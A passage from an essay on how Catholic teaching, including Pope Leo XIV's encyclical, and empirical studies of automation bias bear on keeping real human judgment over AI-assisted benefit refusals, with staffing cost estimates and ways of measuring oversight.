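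A confidence percentage may help less. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict, with an AI's help, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Seeing the AI's confidence helped people trust it at the right times but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. If so, the missing hospital letter is probably more useful to the clerk than the warning about one recommendation in three.

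The closest test of the fourth screen comes from Chenglei Si and colleagues, who asked 80 online workers to check factual claims. When ChatGPT gave a wrong explanation, workers tended to believe it. They did so less when shown arguments for and against the claim, but they still did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine. A clerk might likewise do about as well by looking through the original papers, if she had time.

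Explanations work best when they make checking easier. In five experiments, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. People followed wrong advice less often if the explanation greatly reduced the work of checking it. A link to the page that mentions the hospital makes checking easier for the clerk, while three paragraphs about how the software weighed the evidence would give her more to read.

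Software can also make people think before they accept its advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried several ways to do this, such as asking for the person's own decision first or making them wait for the AI's. These reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An office that chose software by staff preference might therefore choose a design that does less to prevent overreliance.

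No participant in these experiments had to defend an override to a manager. A better screen can give the clerk a reason to doubt a refusal, but she may still send it if her manager counts how many claims she finishes.

### Can a programmer code impartiality?

The Rome Call's principles may be too general to put into code. Suppose the benefits software assesses 100 claims from each of two groups, and unfounded claims are more common in group A.

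| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfounded claims | 40 | 20 |
| Refusals recommended | 40 | 20 |
| Recommended refusals that are correct | 30 | 15 |
| Valid claims wrongly marked for refusal | 10 of 60 (17%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |

The software looks impartial by two measures. In both groups, three-quarters of the refusals it recommends are correct, and it finds three-quarters of the unfounded claims. But someone with a valid claim is nearly three times as likely to face a wrongful refusal in group A as in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when predictions are imperfect and the groups have different rates of unfounded claims. A developer can equalize the rates of wrongful refusal only by making at least one of the other two measures unequal.

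The principle of impartiality doesn't specify which kind of equality matters more. Benanti seems to recognize the general problem, since he told Tews that making the Call operational is "very different". He regards the Call as a cultural movement that will have succeeded when nobody needs it any more.

Developers can now train language models on principles written in ordinary words, without first turning values into tables of numbers. Vague principles are therefore easier to use, but they are still vague. A model trained to be impartial will still favour one kind of equality over another, and the clerk will see only its recommendation.

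### Who decides what counts as moral?

A company that builds its own values into the software may settle much of the decision before the clerk sees the claim. Suppose that, in the name of fairness, the company adds a rule that treats every late form as the claimant's fault unless she has uploaded proof of a good reason. The software then doesn't classify the disabled woman's claim as uncertain, so it doesn't prompt the clerk for input, and the rule has made the machine harder to overrule.

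Benanti raised a version of this problem in Harvard Business Review Italia in 2019. He asked what would follow if a customer "personalized" an AI system's ethical framework, and whether an employee should obey conscience, a religious tradition, the company or the customer when values conflict. He left both questions for the ethics manager to answer. An ethics manager paid by the company may find it hard to tell employees to follow their consciences.

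Pope Leo XIV addresses the same problem in paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He says that calling for the "alignment" of AI, meaning work to make its behaviour fit human values, is not enough, and that people must also be able to debate a system's ethical framework in public and judge it by a common idea of social justice. Otherwise, he warns, whoever controls AI will build a private morality into it as its "invisible infrastructure". A "more moral AI is not enough", he writes, if a few people determine its morality. He wants politics to be able to slow things down so that communities can still take part and ask questions.

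In paragraph 111, Leo asks developers to embed values in their work, with transparency and responsibility towards the communities affected, so he isn't rejecting algorethics. He objects to developers doing this alone. To meet that objection, the benefits office would have to at least publish the rule about late forms and let claimants challenge it.

Some Catholics had criticized AI ethics more harshly before the Rome Call existed. In *L'éthique et l'intelligence artificielle*, an article in a Quebec magazine, Ravet (2018) feared that ethical reflection on AI could become cosmetic, reassuring the public while doing little to challenge the technological ideology that serves Silicon Valley and Wall Street.

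Archbishop Paglia, an ally of Benanti, partly answers the concern that algorethics leaves morality to a few engineers. Piccione (2023), in *Vincenzo Paglia appeals to the need for an ethics of algorithms*, reports his view that algorethics addresses society as a whole, along with governments and companies, and should serve as "an orientation and guide" rather than an instrument of containment. But if algorethics only guides, it can't stop a supplier from adopting a harsh rule.

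Benanti goes further in his response to the encyclical. In Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*, he says that algorithmic decisions affecting communities must face "real forms of democratic control". He sees the main problem as the concentration of computing power in a few private hands, not the algorithm itself. He therefore seems to accept Leo's condition, though he doesn't explain how a community would control a particular piece of software.

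His earlier work suggests one way. He told Bernardoni that independent bodies should certify machines under a government framework, using algorithms that test for the four abilities he wants. This would stop suppliers from certifying their own machines, but whoever wrote the tests would still choose the values. If a legislature set the standard after hearing from disabled people, and the certifier only checked compliance, engineers would make fewer of those choices.

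Changing the rule about late forms in this way could help every claimant who had been in hospital, whereas a clerk who overrules a refusal helps only one. But voters worried about fraud might choose a stricter rule than the supplier's. The woman would then need a clerk who could still make an exception.

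## What conditions do religious writers set for human judgment to be real?

A clerk can make an exception for the disabled woman only if the employer gives the clerk time to read the claim and the authority to pay it. Better software can't give the clerk that authority. Religious writers have proposed conditions for institutions as well as machines, though often in general terms. Pope Leo XIV gives the fullest account in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, basing it on subsidiarity.

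### Decisions close to the people they affect

Subsidiarity limits what higher bodies may take over from lower ones. According to CAPP-USA, a Catholic lay foundation, Pope Pius XI stated the principle most clearly in 1931. In paragraph 70 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo places decisions at the "closest level possible to the persons involved", so that nobody simply receives a decision that others have already taken. Governments must still create the conditions in which smaller bodies can act.

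In paragraph 71 Leo says that the highest level in the digital world is the large companies that hold the expertise and data, not the state. A company that supplies benefits software to a government office is therefore in some ways above that office. Leo asks for transparency, accountability and real participation, including "independent checks" and "avenues for recourse". In paragraph 72 he wants states and international bodies to make rules that give local communities a say in matters such as employment and access to services.

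Recourse would let the claimant appeal after a refusal. An independent check would let an outsider measure how often the software is wrong, and participation would let disabled people object to the rule about late forms before anyone lost an income because of it. Leo's objection in paragraph 109 to "mere oversight" of standards set elsewhere supports involving disabled people this early, and it implies that the office itself would need the power to change the rule.

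Local judgment can be biased or inconsistent. An official in a small town may dislike a claimant's family, and people with the same disability should get the same benefit wherever they live. Subsidiarity can allow for these problems, since it leaves to lower bodies only what they can do well. A parliament could set the eligibility rules for a disability benefit, and a local official could decide whether a claimant meets them.

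A writer in the National Catholic Reporter thinks subsidiarity requires alternatives to Silicon Valley's products, such as open-source AI or systems from companies that share a religious community's values. These alternatives would give the community more influence over the software, but a clerk with two minutes for each claim would be no better off.

### Slower adoption, and sometimes refusal

Leo writes in paragraph 106 that asking for rigorous evaluation and even a slower pace is a form of care, because technology grows faster than the laws and institutions that should govern it. He asks for robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who don't abdicate their responsibility. Leo XIV (2026), in *Membri dell’“Institut International des Sciences Administratives”*, quoted this passage to specialists in public administration on 28 August and told them that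 entrusting decisions about human life to machines is a grave problem today.

A slower pace can keep an office from installing software before it learns that its reviewers can't keep up. The delay helps only if the office uses it to test the reviewers. It can also hurt claimants, who may wait longer for money that the software would have paid promptly, and Leo does not weigh that harm in the passage.

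In his speech of 30 October, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), Leo XIV said that people already know many of the ethical principles for AI but lack institutions able to apply them. The Associated Press used this point as the headline of its article, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). Leo wants independent supervision so that people can examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain a remedy. One of his examples is a person put on a list of suspects. Someone who doesn't know about the list can't challenge it, so a right of recourse has to include being told.

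In the same speech, Leo repeated that people must sometimes reject an application of AI. This is the only condition that addresses a system whose purpose is wrong. If a government bought software to find excuses for refusing disabled people, careful reviewers would only make it work better.

The Church needs outside checks too. *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures* (2026) argues that organizations, "whether a church or a bank", can drift from their values without noticing and need outsiders to tell them. Leo admits in paragraph 138 of the encyclical that journalists helped to expose abuse in the Church. Vatican City's AI rules don't yet meet this standard, because they mostly leave its offices to check their own systems.

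### Judging before seeing the advice

Religious courts found ways to limit anchoring long before computers. According to the Mishnah, the early collection of Jewish law, the lowest-ranking judges speak first in capital cases, which keeps them from following the most senior. Catholic canon law requires each judge on a panel to bring a written, reasoned conclusion to the meeting where the panel decides. A benefits office could likewise ask the clerk to record her own decision before the software shows its recommendation. This would also give her daily practice in judging claims, which should slow any loss of skill.

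Xu and colleagues found that fewer doctors deferred to an AI when they answered first. But judging first doesn't seem to raise average accuracy. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Doctors who began with ordinary resources scored 75 per cent, then 82 per cent after consulting the AI. Those who saw the AI's analysis from the start scored 85 per cent. The difference between 82 and 85 per cent could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

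The AI scored 87 per cent by itself, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice. The trial therefore shows mainly how well doctors use good advice, and provides little evidence about whether they resist bad advice.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI was anchoring on the doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of the cases where the doctor had typed in an answer first, and in 3 per cent of the others. A second opinion isn't worth much if the software has already read the first, so the benefits office should hide the clerk's answer from the software until it has produced its own.

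Judging first took the doctors about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. It can also make people stubborn. In another experiment, veterinary radiologists who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it.

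*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* notes that many approved imaging products already have the radiologist read the scan first, so hospitals could adopt this practice without new inventions.

### Does telling people they are responsible help?

Many of the religious texts rely on responsibility to make officials careful. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested a secular version of this idea with 96 doctors in China. Every doctor diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could change the answer. The researchers told each group of doctors something different about responsibility.

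| What the doctors were told | Final answers correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Doctor and AI developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% |

A statement of full responsibility made almost no difference, while reminders at the moment of disagreement helped considerably. Each group had only 24 doctors, and the drop for shared responsibility could be chance. Liu and Wu warn that doctors might start to ignore the reminders. The doctors who got them also changed their answers more often than those given no special message, so the reminders may have worked partly by making doctors take good advice seriously.

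This counts against a bare rule that "a human is responsible", such as the one in the US bishops' list. It counts less against the evangelical signers, because they had God's judgment in mind, which a believer might take more seriously than a paragraph on a screen.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that offices require a written reason for agreeing with the software as well as for disagreeing. Agreeing would then no longer be the easier choice, though a clerk might paste the same sentence into every file. Apparently nobody has tested whether this rule improves judgment.

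### A second reader

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram so that the second can catch the first's mistakes, and others settle any disagreement. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with those who followed a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had done that reading. People may therefore be more likely to rubber-stamp another person's judgment than a machine's.

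Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 against 85.0 per cent), because it raised more false alarms. The same paper describes a trial in which an AI replaced the second radiologist. The clinic found about as many cancers with half the independent human readings, but the number of disagreements that someone had to settle rose by 38 per cent.

Another limit is that a further reading corrects the AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them, as *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out. The hospital letter isn't in the woman's file, so a second clerk who reads the file won't find it either, and somebody has to ask her.

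### A hearing, and an official who is free to refuse

Canon law requires a Church authority to hear, as far as possible, the people whose rights its decision could injure, and to give at least brief written reasons. For the benefits office, this would mean calling the woman before refusing her claim. She could supply what is missing from her file, and the official would have to consider her as a person, as Leo's remarks about mercy require.

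Experience with appeals suggests that hearings change results. In recent years, British tribunals have decided most appeals over the main disability benefit in the claimant's favour, often because of what the claimant said in person. This evidence is only indirect, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and these appeals were not against AI. No one seems to have run a direct test, which would call some claimants but not others before an AI-assisted refusal and compare the errors in the two groups.

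The call is useless unless the official has the authority to pay the claim against the recommendation. She may also need protection if she refuses to take part. Pope John Paul II wrote in 1995 that health workers who refuse to assist in abortion or euthanasia must not suffer disciplinary, financial or professional harm for it. The same protection would suit a clerk who won't certify that she has considered claims she hasn't read. It would protect her conscience, but her manager could give the claims to someone who signs faster. The claimants would benefit only if her refusal also made the office review its quota. This proposal also appears untested.

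### Training, and time without AI

In his advice on education, Leo recommends learning when not to use AI and, in paragraph 146, calls for rhythms that include silence, study and reading. Both address the loss of judgment through disuse. A course is probably not enough, since planted errors still lowered the scores of the Pakistani doctors who had completed 20 hours of training.

Long experience may protect people better from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI had sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers correctly rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. In the mammogram experiment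 described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, however, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

People gain experience by deciding cases themselves, which is a reason to have periods without AI. In 2013, the US aviation regulator similarly encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Observant Jews put their screens away every Sabbath, which shows that a community can keep such a habit for generations. It is unknown whether an AI-free day each month would preserve a clerk's judgment.

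### An office that adopts every condition

Suppose the benefits office accepts all of this. It still receives 240 claims a day, and the software recommends paying 180 and refusing 60. The office pays most of the 180 without review, but an official decides every claim that the software would refuse.

If officials saw only those 60 files, they would know what the software had recommended, and judging first would be pointless. So the office mixes in 20 of the claims the software would pay. The figures below are invented but plausible.

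| Task | Cases a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file and decide before seeing the recommendation | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Hear the claimant before refusing | 50 | 15 | 750 |
| Second official decides if the first disagrees with the software | 16 | 20 | 320 |
| Decide test files with planted recommendations | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| All tasks | | | 2,750 |

An official with six hours a day for casework has 360 minutes, so the office needs eight officials instead of the one who had two minutes for each claim. At $60,000 each, the seven extra officials cost $420,000 a year, or $7 for each of the office's approximately 60,000 annual claims.

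Most awards still go out the same day. Refusals may take a week, because people don't always answer the phone. The manager drops the daily target, and the office gets the right to change the supplier's rule about late forms after consulting disabled people. The office hardly needs separate AI-free days, since officials already decide 80 files a day without help.

The other 160 claims are granted without anyone reading them. Taken literally, Pope Francis's demand that decisions always stay with people would rule this out. But a claimant doesn't need mercy to receive what she asked for, and Pope Leo's strongest objections concern people whom a system excludes. A Catholic hospital would have less freedom to divide its cases this way, because *Antiqua et Nova* reserves every treatment decision for a person.

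### Measuring whether anyone judged

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways to check human oversight under the EU's AI Act. An inspector can use a checklist to ask whether the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The official with 240 claims a day could have passed this checklist. The inspector can instead watch reviewers at work and count how often they notice faulty outputs and override them correctly.

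Asking reviewers how confident they are is no better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them, and others found evidence of them but misread it.

The office's four test files avoid this problem. They are old claims with known answers, so no real claimant loses anything. Two have a wrong recommendation and two have a right one, so an official can't do well by rejecting every recommendation. Staff should know that test files exist, but not which ones they are. Each official would see about 60 wrong recommendations in a year, which is enough to reveal a serious weakness but too few to rank good officials.

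If people judge before they see the AI's advice, their reliance on it can also be measured. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a standard method for this, in which people answer, see the advice and answer again. The office would collect the same information every day.

| Measure | What would suggest real judgment | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Officials override wrong recommendations far more often than right ones | A low rate may only mean that the software is good |
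| Time per case | Difficult files take longer, and officials open the key papers | An open file may be unread |
| Changes after seeing the advice | Officials change wrong answers and keep right ones | Someone has to know the right answer |
| Planted errors | Officials catch most of them and accept sound advice | Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Reversals on appeal | Few refusals fail on appeal | Many people never appeal |
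| Written reasons | They mention facts about this claimant | A language model can write them |

The office shouldn't set a target for any of these. If managers required officials to override one recommendation in ten, officials would override that many whether or not the overrides were justified. The office should also publish its results, because researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

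These measures are better at showing that judgment is missing than at showing that it is present. An official could catch every planted error and still not care what happens to the claimants.

### Do these conditions remove the savings?

Hiring seven more people would reduce the savings a manager bought the software to achieve, but in this example it wouldn't eliminate them. Without the software, reading all 240 files and hearing the same 50 people would take 5,550 minutes a day, which would require 16 officials. With it, the office would need eight. A hospital that had to review every treatment might save nothing.

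The religious answer is that some of the original savings were never real. Leo writes in paragraph 83 of the encyclical that development isn't truly human if it shifts costs and burdens onto others. Skipping a 15-minute call to the woman saves the office about $10 of an official's time, but she bears the loss if a mistaken refusal then leaves her without her home. Leo also rejects efficiency as the ultimate measure of value. At the encyclical's launch, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) linked it to Pope Francis's earlier warning against measuring human worth by utility.

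Leo welcomes technology that relieves people of repetitive or dangerous work, but says in paragraph 156 that employers should accompany each new use of AI with verifiable measures to protect jobs, retrain staff and let them participate. In paragraph 164 he says that requirements, such as that people be able to understand and contest decisions, don't hold innovation back but make it "civilized and humane".

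This is a strong answer to a company that wants higher profits, but a weaker one when the money would otherwise help other people in need. If the government fixes the office's budget, spending $420,000 on officials may leave that much less for home care. Leo's preference for the most vulnerable doesn't settle a conflict between two vulnerable groups.

An office that can afford only one official could still let the software pay the claims it classes as sound and leave the other 60 to her. At 20 minutes each, she would finish 18 a day if she made no phone calls. The office would then have to ask for more staff or explain to the remaining claimants why they must wait.
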